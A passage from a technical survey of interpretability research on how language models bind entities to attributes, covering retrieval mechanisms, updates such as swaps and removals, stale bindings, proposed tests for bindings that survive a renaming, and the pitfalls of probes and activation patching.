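Gur-Arieh and colleagues also wrote a formula that predicts how likely each answer is when the mechanisms disagree. Let p, l and r be the places in the original list that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The formula gives the answer in group i this score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on p, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Fitting the formula to the model's behaviour gives the weights w and the curve's width σ(p), which can vary with the place in the list. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities.

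In the example with Ann and Tim, p is 2, l is 1 and r is 3. Jam gets the peak of the bell curve. Ale gets a smaller share of the curve plus the lexical weight, and pie gets a smaller share plus the reflexive weight. Tea gets only the tail. The curve reflects the model's imprecise record of position, while the other two terms each support exactly one answer.

The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B's answers about 20 musicians. They covered all 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, averaged 150 patches for each, and held some combinations out for testing. They compared the formula's predictions with the model's actual probabilities using Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for ones that don't overlap. The full formula averaged 0.95. A version that put all the probability on the exact position averaged 0.44, which is worse than giving every answer the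 same probability.

| Version of the formula | Question asks for first item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
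| Same chance for every answer | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Removing the lexical term makes little difference for questions about the first item, and removing the reflexive term makes little difference for questions about the third. The table also shows that position alone does much better once the formula allows for its imprecision, so comparing 0.95 with 0.44 exaggerates the need for the lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

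The 95% figure measures how closely the formula matches average probabilities after a patch, not how many individual answers it predicts. The formula also fit well in other tests, scoring between 0.92 and 0.95 for Qwen2.5 7B on the same task and for both models on a task about sports.

The mechanisms also affect each other in ways the formula leaves out. When the lexical and positional mechanisms pointed to nearby places, the lexical signal became stronger and the positional one weaker. When the lexical and reflexive mechanisms pointed to nearby places, the reflexive signal suppressed the lexical one. But when the researchers made position agree with whichever of the other two was dominant, the model almost always gave the answer they agreed on. The mechanisms agree in this way in ordinary text, which helps explain how a model can answer correctly despite its poor record of position.

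### Longer and less regular text

Lists of identical sentences are unusual, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler between the groups. They drew it from 1,000 sentences, such as "this is a known fact", that introduce no new people or things. They inserted up to 500 tokens between one group and the next, for a total of about 10,000.

In Gemma 2 2B, the mix of mechanisms stayed much the same until the text was about ten times its original length. After that, lexical retrieval became less common, while positional retrieval and answers from nearby groups became slightly more common. The model's record of each group's position also became less exact, and at 10,000 tokens it had nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this combination could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

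They also varied the wording, so that one object "is stored in" a box and another "ended up in" one, and the results didn't change. Both tests still leave out much of what makes real text difficult, because the filler contains nothing else to keep track of and each entity keeps the same name throughout.

### The mix depends on the model's design

All nine of those models use the standard design, with rotary position embeddings in every layer. Many newer models use a mixed design, in which the position encoding varies from layer to layer. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models, 13 with the standard design and 9 with a mixed one. The tests used 20 groups and asked about every kind of item, and the results were combined across all ten tasks.

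Positional retrieval was the most common of the three mechanisms in every standard model, but either lexical or reflexive retrieval was more common in every mixed model. The table gives the percentage of patches that produced each result in five of the models.

| Model | Design | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Other answer | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Standard | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 |
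| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 8.0 |
| Command R7B | Mixed | 21.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 30.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Mixed | 20.9 | 19.7 | 42.5 | 14.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 2B | Mixed | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 |

The two designs overlap. Llama 3.1 8B is barely more positional than Command R7B, and the difference between the designs does not appear in every task. The models also differ in many other ways, such as training data.

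To isolate the effect of design, Enouen and Galhotra examined small models of 665 million parameters that other researchers had trained with the same settings. One used rotary embeddings in every layer. Another restricted attention to nearby tokens in half of its layers, which did not make it less positional. A third restricted attention in the same way and removed the rotary embeddings from its remaining layers. On the boxes task, the third model's ratio of positional to word-based answers was 0.14, about half the first model's 0.30.

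A probe read a box's place in the list with 94.8% accuracy from the first model's activations, but with only 82.7% from the third model's. It identified the object in the box with about 99% accuracy for both models. The third model had therefore kept the link between object and box while its record of order got worse.

A model that relies on words makes more mistakes when the words are alike. Enouen and Galhotra hid four numbers in a long text, each with its own four-word label, and asked for one of them. When the labels had no words in common, the first model answered correctly 97.0% of the time and the third 88.2%. When the labels shared two of their four words, the scores fell to 84.6% and 57.4%. A model that has to call people "the first client" and "the second client" instead of using their names could make similar mistakes, although this experiment did not test descriptions of people.

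### Which mechanisms depend on the label?

Positional retrieval depends least on the entity's name. Once the model has identified which group the question is about, it can find the attribute from that group's place in the order alone. But it usually identifies the group by matching a name in the question, such as "Carla", to the same name in the story.

One of the BigToM experiments by Prakash and colleagues separates these two steps. They gave Llama a story and asked about a character who wasn't in it, and the model answered "unknown". They then replaced the activation at the character's name in the question with one from a run whose story did include that character. The model now gave an answer from the original story, even though the name still didn't appear there. The new activation evidently supplied the character's number, which the later steps could use without a matching name.

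Lexical retrieval depends on the word in the question. In one test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped that word from drawing on any items in the list. Gemma 2 2B still answered 90% of questions correctly when the answer came after the queried item, so the word alone was enough to start the search. In another test, they replaced the queried name in the donor text with one absent from the original, such as Max instead of Ann. The lexical search then found no match, so the model relied on position instead, and its answers scattered around the right one.

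Reflexive retrieval uses a pointer to the answer word itself. The pointer to "pie" retrieved "pie" even though the word had a different position and owner in the original text, so the pointer must identify the word rather than its position or owner. When the word was missing from the text, as with "cod", the pointer retrieved nothing.

In these experiments, the word in the question either appeared in the list exactly or was missing from it. They therefore can't show whether lexical and reflexive retrieval depend on the exact word or would also work with another label that has the same meaning.

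The effect of renaming depends on whether the changed label is in the question or the answer. Suppose a text says "Ben loves jam" and the model must refer to Ben as "B". To answer "What does B love?", the model has to connect B to Ben before it can use either his place in the list or the information stored under his name. The question "Who loves jam?" contains no name to connect, but reflexive retrieval would lead the model to the token "Ben", which it would then have to replace with "B" before writing its answer.

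Other influences can affect the final choice of word. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines how models choose a pronoun for someone when the text also mentions another person with a different pronoun. One mechanism retrieves the pronoun bound to the person's occupation, and another repeats the most recent pronoun. Together with stereotypes about occupations, these accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' choices. A model can therefore write the wrong pronoun even when its activations still contain the link to the right one.

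## How are bindings kept and updated as a text goes on?

In most of the experiments so far, the facts stay the same throughout the text, but real texts often change them. Suppose Ann has a pie and Ben has a jar of jam, and then they swap. A model could rewrite its record when it reaches the swap, so that Ann's tag matches the jam's. Or it could leave the record unchanged and account for the swap only when a question requires it.

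The difference matters for renaming, because a new label is also a change partway through a text. A model that leaves its record unchanged could keep the old link and add that "B" means Ben. The studies below changed facts rather than labels, so they are only indirect evidence about renaming.

### Swapped boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026) compared the two possibilities in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their main example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Next come an instruction to swap the items in R and S and a question about what R contains.

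On Feng and Steinhardt's account, R and the rabbit share tag 0, S and the sock share tag 1, and T and the toy share tag 2. Under the first hypothesis, a global state update, the model re-encodes the whole situation straight after the swap, so its activations now pair R with the sock and S with the rabbit. Under the second, retrieval-conditioned rebinding, the original tags stay where they are. When a question mentions a box with tag k, the model applies this rule, where i and j are the tags of the two swapped boxes:

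ρ(k) = j if k = i

ρ(k) = i if k = j

ρ(k) = k otherwise

It then retrieves the object whose original tag is ρ(k). For a question about R, the rule turns 0 into 1, and the object with tag 1 is the sock. For a question about S, it turns 1 into 0, and the object with tag 0 is the rabbit. T keeps tag 2, so its answer is still the toy.

To choose between the hypotheses, Oh and Demberg patched activations between prompts that differed in one detail, such as the object in Box S. They found that Gemma 2 9B took "sock" directly from the place where the word first appeared. If the model had rewritten its record, information about the sock should have reached the answer by way of Box R after the swap. Information about the boxes took a different route, which affected the answer only from the swap sentence onwards.

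They also patched the full stop after the swap sentence, which affected only the box that the swap question referred to. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect, and it affected all three boxes. So some information about the swap is present before the question, but that full stop doesn't hold a complete new list of contents. The test could have missed a list spread over several other tokens.

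Oh and Demberg then searched for the attention heads responsible, working backwards from the answer with path patching, which changes only what one head passes to another. Some heads carry information about the boxes along the swap sentence, others use it to pick out the right tag, and a last group uses the tag to fetch the object. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to answer 89% of questions correctly when the researchers replaced the output of all the others with an average. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects.

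One group of heads seemed to select which position to attend to. To test this, the researchers copied only the group's attention weights from a second prompt, in which the right object came first in the list instead of second. This should make the heads attend to the first object in the original prompt, the rabbit, and the score of "rabbit" rose by 6.79. In a control, the second prompt kept the order of the boxes but had an egg in place of the sock, and copying its weights raised the score of "egg" by only 0.26. This small effect is unsurprising because attention weights carry no content themselves. The much larger rise for "rabbit" shows that these heads help to select the position.

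Oh and Demberg then tested whether the heads do this by comparing tags, in an experiment much like Feng and Steinhardt's double swap. They changed the tag in the query, the tags in the keys, or both. If the heads compare the two, changing either alone should move attention to the wrong place, and changing both should move it back. The last three columns of the table show how far attention moved towards the other tag.

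| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, selected heads | Heads kept | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 38 of 672 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 83 of 768 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 42 of 672 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 40 of 1,024 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

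Gemma 2 9B behaves as predicted, and Gemma 3 12B shows the same pattern much more weakly. In the Llama models, changing the query has little effect, and changing both the query and the key doesn't make the two effects cancel out. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama carries the binding information mainly in the keys. In all four models, a small set of heads can handle the swap, but only the Gemma results support the idea that they do it by matching tags.

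### Putting things in and taking them out

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests more complex changes than a single swap between lettered boxes. Its prompts use seven boxes and up to 12 instructions, each of which puts an object into a box, removes one, or moves one between boxes. Each prompt ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete.

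They trained two kinds of probe on the activation at that final "the". Global probes predicted which box each object was in, and local probes predicted only whether each object was in the box the question was about. In CodeLlama 13B, the global probes stayed below 30% accuracy (chance is about 12%), while the local probes came close to 90% (chance is about 50%). These figures count only objects that the text mentions, which makes the test harder. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) points out that trivial cases accounted for most of the accuracy in an influential early study of this kind.

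Tang and colleagues also probed the box numbers inside the instructions, in case the model updates each box as it reads and stores the result there. The probe was 88% accurate, but only because most objects are not in any given box. When it reported an object as present, it was right just 13% of the time. They also checked whether the model applies the changes one after another in successive layers once it reaches the question. If it did, earlier states of the box should be readable in earlier layers, but they weren't. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers everything relevant to the box in parallel when the question arrives.

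In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), however, some models trained to predict where objects end up after a series of rearrangements learned to combine the rearrangements with one another to work out the result. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models had less need for this because each instruction contained the object's name, so the models could look up the right words without following every step.

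Putting an object into a box turned out to work much like binding it to the box in the opening description. The attention heads that retrieve the object overlap in the two cases. The heads that first attach the object to the box are mostly different, but they do the same job and pass on the object's place in the order in the same format.

Removal works differently, and less well. The researchers compared objects' scores as the next word with and without an instruction to remove one of them. The instruction raised the scores of most objects in the text but raised the removed object's score less, so that object fell behind the others. It also fell behind, though by less, when the question was about another box. That would make sense if the model marks the object as removed without recording which box it left.

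A probe could detect that an object had been removed from a box, both at the object's name and at the box number. Tang and colleagues then erased the directions the probe relied on at each of these tokens separately. Erasing them at the object's name often made the model include the object in its answer again, but erasing them at the box number had no effect on the answer, even though the probe had been more accurate there.

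If the mark applies everywhere, it should cause errors whenever the box matters. The researchers tested this on 300 examples each of three kinds of text. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object, and how many of those errors disappeared when the researchers erased the mark in the best single layer.

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B, errors | Llama 3.1 70B, errors | CodeLlama, fixed | Llama, fixed |
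|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes "the hat" from Box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The first situation is ambiguous, since a reader could take the instruction as a mistake about where the hat was. In the second, which is unambiguous, the larger model still dropped the wrong pill in about a quarter of cases. The larger model hardly ever failed in the third, so the 50% in its last column is based on only about three errors.

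Neither Tang and colleagues nor Oh and Demberg found a complete, updated record of the boxes. In both studies, the model combined the original facts with the changes at the end. The studies differ in how a change takes effect. A swap redirects the model from one tag to another, whereas a removal makes a particular word less likely. Removals could cause trouble for renaming because they attach to a word. If two entities share a label, a change to one can affect the other, as happened with the pills.

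### Written down but not read

If researchers can't find an updated record, the model may never write one, or it may write something it doesn't later read. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, distinguished these possibilities using the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values a model computes at each token so that later tokens can attend to them.

In one of their texts, Box F contains a needle and Box B contains something else. The text then gives an instruction to swap the boxes' contents, without naming the items. The researchers hid the descriptions of the boxes from the question and left only the swap sentence visible. Any correct answer then had to come from the keys and values at the swap sentence, which the model had computed with the descriptions still visible.

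Without further training, three models answered between 0% and 6% of these questions correctly. Wu and Shomali then trained a small add-on that changed how the question and answer tokens read the cache but left the cache unchanged. Accuracy rose to between 75% and 100%. An add-on trained for the same number of steps with the descriptions visible never exceeded 25%. The cache already contained the information, but the original models could not use it effectively to answer the questions.

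This qualifies what Tang and colleagues found at the instructions. They had probed only the last layer there, whereas Wu and Shomali traced the information to the middle of the model, in layers 12 to 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Wu and Shomali did that tracing in short programs with lines such as "a = b + 1", where the cache held the old value of b and the model did the addition only when asked for a. Their result therefore doesn't show that the model updates its record. They also caution that their add-on may do some of the computing itself instead of just reading a stored result.

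The original model also uses this part of the cache, but only to locate the number, which it then takes from the text. In one program, a is 14, b is 18, c is 20 and d is 11, and the next line sets a to b + 1, so the right answer for a is 19. The researchers replaced the keys and values at that line with those from a program that sets a to c + 1. The original model then answered 21 in 64% of cases, compared with under 1% before. When they also hid the line that gives c its value, it never answered 21. Zhou found a similar division in lists of facts that don't change. Replacing the whole activation at the end of a question with one from another text made Qwen2.5 7B choose the position that the other question asked about in 81% of cases, but the model gave the fact at that position in its own text.

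Information is available if some procedure can extract it from the activations, and the model uses it if changing it changes what the model does. The swap sentence shows that information can be available for a task without being used for it, while the same tokens matter for something else. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports more generally that many of the features a probe relies on have little influence on behaviour.

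### When an old fact wins

If a model leaves the original facts in place, it can still give them as wrong answers. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, call this error stale binding, where the model picks the right variable but gives an out-of-date value. In one of their dialogues, a user prefers to learn visually, later switches to reading, and then mentions that the visual preference is no longer current. Asked for the latest preference, Qwen2.5 7B answers "visual".

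In a simpler test, a text repeatedly assigned new values to one variable. Of Qwen's 333 errors, 331 were earlier values of that variable. Qwen made almost no errors on equally long texts without reassignments, so length alone doesn't explain these mistakes.

In dialogues where the models answered with an old value, the current value could still be read from their last layer. A probe there assigned it an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama, compared with at most 6.4% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a different test, in which a probe found the right value on 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong.

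Guo and colleagues trace the error to attention. After adjusting for length, the share of Qwen's attention that went to old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when it failed than when it succeeded. When they manually shifted attention towards the current value, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 42% to 89%, and no correct answer became wrong. A cruder version that applied the same shift to every text fixed only 13 of 491 such errors in Qwen2.5 14B. The method also needs a separate program to identify the current value, so it shows that the model could have used that value, but not how to make it do so in ordinary text.

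A binding that works just after an update can fail later. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, researchers tried to repair failures by replacing the key at the update with one from a successful run. This corrected 93% of the failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 9% when the rest of the dialogue, including a later mention of the old value, came before the question.

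Larger models make the same kind of mistake when the changes are complicated enough. Given logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18, and the length limit cut off another nine of its responses. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt included the current state. Nobody outside the companies can inspect these models' activations, so the cause may not be the same as in Qwen.

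Giving Ben a new label is like an update in one respect, because the old label stays in the text and can compete with the new one. So a model that goes back to "Ben" after switching to "B" might still have recorded the new label correctly.

### The current entity and the one before

A model can use the information it carries forward to handle updates and to compare neighbouring entities. The second use explains the two copies of each trait that Bogdan and Lindsey found in Qwen3 32B. An ordinary probe would probably have missed the second copy, because it tests for "tall" along the same direction everywhere, and a model might encode "this person is tall" and "the previous person was tall" quite differently.

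Their multi-slot probe allows for this. It contains several classifiers, called slots, each with its own direction for every trait. For each character in the text, a router reads the activation at a token and decides how much weight to give each slot:

prediction for character e at token t = softmax( Σₖ αₖ(e, t) · Wₖ h(t) )

Here h(t) is the activation, Wₖ is the classifier for slot k, and αₖ(e, t) is the weight that e's router gives that slot. The probe learns the classifiers and routers together by predicting every character's trait at every later full stop, with no roles assigned to the slots in advance.

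Bogdan and Lindsey trained the probe on 10,000 prompts, in which each character's description implied one of 15 traits. The probe was right 29.7% of the time with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. One slot specialised in the character being described and another in the character just before, and the weights of these two slots had a correlation of only 0.11. The traits of characters further back were much harder to read, except for those of the first character, which stayed readable far into the text.

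To find out when the model uses the second copy, the researchers changed Bob's tokens in short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." This affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?" but had almost no effect on answers about whether anyone was tall or what the tall person was called. Adding a direction for "the previous person is uncool" at the word "cool" made the model more likely to answer that two neighbours had opposite traits.

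So whether a model uses a piece of information depends on the task, and no single test can show whether it does. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found another such split, in which one set of directions controlled the value a model reported and a separate set controlled the value it reasoned with. After a renaming, a model could therefore answer a direct question about Ben correctly but fail a different task that depends on the same link, or the reverse.

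The limits of the second copy may explain why many models make mistakes on "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". Bogdan and Lindsey paired this sentence with one that reversed the roles for drinks, then asked models who prepared or consumed what. A model could score 75% by getting one fact from each sentence right and guessing the other, so even that accuracy would not show that it understood the sentences.

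Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each fact ends at a different name. The difficulty seems to come from attaching two facts at one word. The two newer models that passed, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, do not have public weights, so the researchers could only suggest explanations. These models might compress "Alice prepares" into a single vector, keep the two facts in separate slots at the same word, or place one of them at the next token.

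A reasoning model can also get around the problem by restating the sentence in its chain of thought as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food", which gives each fact its own tokens. None of these experiments tested this.

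## What would show that a binding survived a change of name?

Suppose a text introduces Ann and Ben by name, and a model then has to refer to Ann as "the baker". If the model still answers questions about her correctly, its activations could be in any of several states. Four of these cover most of what the known mechanisms allow, though a real model could combine them.

The record might be unchanged. In that case, the model connects "the baker" to Ann's original tag and uses that tag just as it would have under her name, changing only the word it writes.

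The new label might get its own tag. The model would then treat "the baker" as a new entry and store a link from the new tag to Ann's. Answering a question about the baker would take an extra step, much as the questions about drinks took two lookbacks.

A model might write the link into its chain of thought, for example as "the baker loves pie", and answer from that sentence. The activations at the original sentence may still contain the old record of the link, but the answer no longer depends on that record.

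Alternatively, the record might degrade or disappear. The model might confuse Ann with Ben, or treat the baker as a new person whose tastes the text never mentions.

### What four tests should show

In one test, researchers train a probe on ordinary texts, with no change of name, to predict which entity-attribute pair a person belongs to from the activation at a mention of that person. They then apply the probe, without retraining, to the activation at the new label.

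Another test uses the differences between tags that Feng and Steinhardt estimated by averaging, taken from the earlier model. If the new label has Ann's old tag, adding the difference between her tag and Ben's should switch the answer from pie to jam.

Researchers can also swap activations between a run that uses the old label and one that uses the new label, to test whether each label's activation works in place of the other's.

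The last test is to ask questions that require the binding. The text must contain at least two entity-attribute pairs, and the model should answer with and without a chain of thought.

The predictions below are inferences from the mechanisms described so far, not experimental results.

| What happened | Old probe | Old tag vectors | Exchanged activations | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record unchanged | Reads the old tag at the new label | Adding the difference at the new label switches the answer | Each label's activation works in the other run | Correct, with or without written reasoning |
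| New tag, linked to the old one | Reads the old tag at the name but not at the new label | Adding the difference at the new label has no reliable effect, but swapping the attributes' tags reverses the answer | The old label's activation works in the new run, but the new label's activation fails in the old run | Correct, perhaps with more errors because of the extra step |
| Link moved into the written reasoning | Reads tags in the restated facts, and perhaps still in the original ones | Once the reasoning is written, only edits to the restated facts switch the answer | Activations from the reasoning change the answer, and those from the original text hardly do | Correct with the reasoning, worse without it |
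| Record degraded or lost | Close to chance, and a newly trained probe does no better | Swapping tags has no reliable effect, but adding the right tag may restore the answer | Activations from the old run repair the new one, and the reverse causes errors | Often wrong, with or without reasoning |

No single column separates all four rows. Correct answers make a lost record unlikely but don't rule it out, and a failed probe could mean either that the record is gone or that the new label has a different tag.

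What causes the renaming also limits the possible results. An instruction that comes after the facts can't change the activations at those facts, only how the model uses those activations. An instruction before the facts could affect how the model stores them, and a training penalty could affect every step.

### Ann becomes the baker

This ordinary text illustrates the row for a new tag: "Ann loves pie, Ben loves jam. Ann has just opened a bakery. The baker gets up at five. What does the baker love?" The old-label version replaces "the baker" with "Ann" throughout.

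Ann and pie have tag 0, and Ben and jam have tag 1. If the additive formula also holds for descriptions, the activation at "the baker" is the sum of a phrase vector and a tag vector. The tag vector is b_E(0) if the model keeps the original record unchanged. If the model creates a new record, the tag vector is b_E(2), and the model has also stored a link from tag 2 to tag 0 somewhere.

Now add Δ_E(1), which is b_E(1) − b_E(0), to the activation at "the baker" in the question:

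unchanged record: b_E(0) + b_E(1) − b_E(0) = b_E(1)

new tag: b_E(2) + b_E(1) − b_E(0)

In the first case, the baker now has Ben's tag, so the model should answer "jam". In the second, the result is neither person's tag. If tags were evenly spaced along a line, the result would be tag 3, which nothing in the text has. Real tags are less regular, so the answer would depend on which existing tag is closest to the result.

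Swapping the tags at "pie" and "jam" should reverse the answer in both cases, because both routes end with the model looking up the attribute that shares Ann's tag. This edit can't distinguish an unchanged record from a new tag, but a reversal would show that the model still relies on the original facts.

To test whether the activation at "the baker" in the question contains tag 0 or tag 2, we can copy it into the old-label run in place of the one at "Ann". If it contains tag 0, the model should still answer "pie". If it contains tag 2, the model has nothing to match it with, because no baker appears in that text. Copying the activation at "Ann" into the new-label run should produce "pie" in both cases, since tag 0 links directly to the pie.

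The result of the exchange depends on the layer, because once the model has followed the link from tag 2 to tag 0, the activation contains Ann's tag either way. Researchers therefore have to repeat the exchange at many layers. They also have to choose which tokens to match, because "the baker" has more tokens than "Ann".

The question is also flawed because bakers and pies often occur together in ordinary writing, so a model could answer "pie" from associations learned in training without using the binding. In half of the test texts, the baker should therefore have the jam instead of the pie.

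### When the written reasoning takes over

The third row of the table is based on the assumption that a model can come to depend on what it has written instead of what it stored while reading. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), using short arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" The models wrote out their steps, reaching B = 5 and then A = 6.

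The researchers trained a separate probe for every token, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No calculation appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that 2 + 3 makes 5. They counted a value as available once some probe read it with more than 90% accuracy.

In Qwen2.5 7B, the probes' best accuracy for B in this kind of problem was 50.5% before the model began writing its reasoning and 100% while it wrote. For A, it rose from 17.9% to at least 97.4%. In a simpler problem that stated "B = 2" outright, the probes decoded B perfectly before the model wrote anything. Eight other models also reached the 90% threshold for A and B only after they started writing.

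Kudo and colleagues then kept the written text fixed and replaced one equation's activations at a time, in blocks of four layers, with those from a problem with different numbers. In Qwen, patching the reasoning often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while patching the original problem had little effect. The model relied on recent text, since a patch worked only if it was in the equation the model was completing or in the latest equation that supplied something needed to complete it.

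"Ann loves pie" resembles "B = 2" because the text states the fact and the model has nothing to calculate, so we would expect to find a record of it in the activations before any reasoning. But if the model then writes "the baker loves pie", its tendency to use recent text suggests that it would use the new sentence. The old record could remain easy to detect but barely influence the answer.

This extrapolates from arithmetic, and from prompts whose worked examples showed the models how to restate each equation. Kudo and colleagues also mention a 2025 study by Kyle Cox in which a probe could predict some answers, such as those to questions about sports, before the reasoning began. They suggest that those questions needed only factual knowledge, so the models did not have to work anything out in writing.

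Keeping the written text fixed shows what the model uses after it has written "the baker loves pie", but not what led it to write "pie". That step may well depend on the original binding. To test this, researchers would have to change the tags before the reasoning starts and let the model write freely. If it then wrote "the baker loves jam", the original binding would still have determined the answer, through the text.

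If tags record order and the model mentions Ben first when it restates the facts, a probe for Ann's old number would also give the wrong result, even though the binding was intact.

### What a probe can get wrong

A probe's success may reflect what the probe learned more than what the model stored. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. Since the labels had no linguistic meaning, a probe could get them right only by memorising which word had which label.

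| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes did equally well on the real task, but the neural network did almost as well on the meaningless one. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the meaningless one selectivity, and they recommend probes with high selectivity.

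In a study of renaming, a probe can most easily memorise the names. If Ann comes first in most of the training texts, the probe could learn that "Ann" means tag 0. It would then fail when the text calls her "the baker", making an intact binding look lost. Shuffling the names between texts and testing on new names would prevent this. Random-label controls are harder to adapt because they assign labels to individual words, while a binding depends on the sentence. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that it is less clear how to build such a control for properties of whole sentences.

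Even a selective probe shows only a correlation. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Edits with the tag vectors would test whether the model uses the tag that a probe reads at "the baker".

The old probe could also fail even though the binding survived, if the model stores Ann's tag in a different slot at "the baker", as Qwen3 32B did with the previous character's trait.

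### What a patch can get wrong

Patching changes the model's behaviour, so it avoids the problem of correlation, but it can also create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that returns whatever number it receives. For an input x, it computes three internal values and combines them:

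internal values: (x, 0, x)

output: 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third value alone determines the output, because the first has no effect on it and the second is always 0. For an input of 1, the values are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the values for an input of 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two values equally, changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

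The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although the patch did not change the third value. The difference in the first value, which normally has no effect, has pushed the second value to a level it never reaches by itself.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They searched for a single direction that encodes which name came first, once in a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, and once in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the model's preference for "Mary" each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model came to prefer "John" on average.

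| What the patch replaced | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the next step cannot read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Replacing one direction in the feed-forward layer's activation had an effect, but replacing the whole activation had none. If the layer held this information, replacing the whole activation should have had at least as much effect. The researchers also replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

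Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test is unreliable. They applied it to the third value in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Once they removed the part that the output can't read, the patch raised the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right explanation too. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that the distinction is artificial in so small a network, where a change of coordinates turns the suspicious direction into the genuine one. They added that in a real transformer such a change would have to mix the activations of separate components.

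The two groups also disagree about what counts as an effect. The direction in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues treat this as a failure to find anything. They show that a patch can remove half of a model's preference by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that an effect of this size still matters, because several components often share a signal and three such contributions together would change the answer.

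Both groups found a direction in the residual stream that changed the answer in 70% to 75% of cases. This is reassuring about the tag vectors, because Feng and Steinhardt also edited the residual stream. Their vectors are averages of differences between activations, whereas the disputed directions came from a search for whatever would change the output. A search for a "renaming direction" would be riskier. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting such directions on many examples and testing them on new ones. Comparing the result with a patch of the whole activation would also be a useful check.

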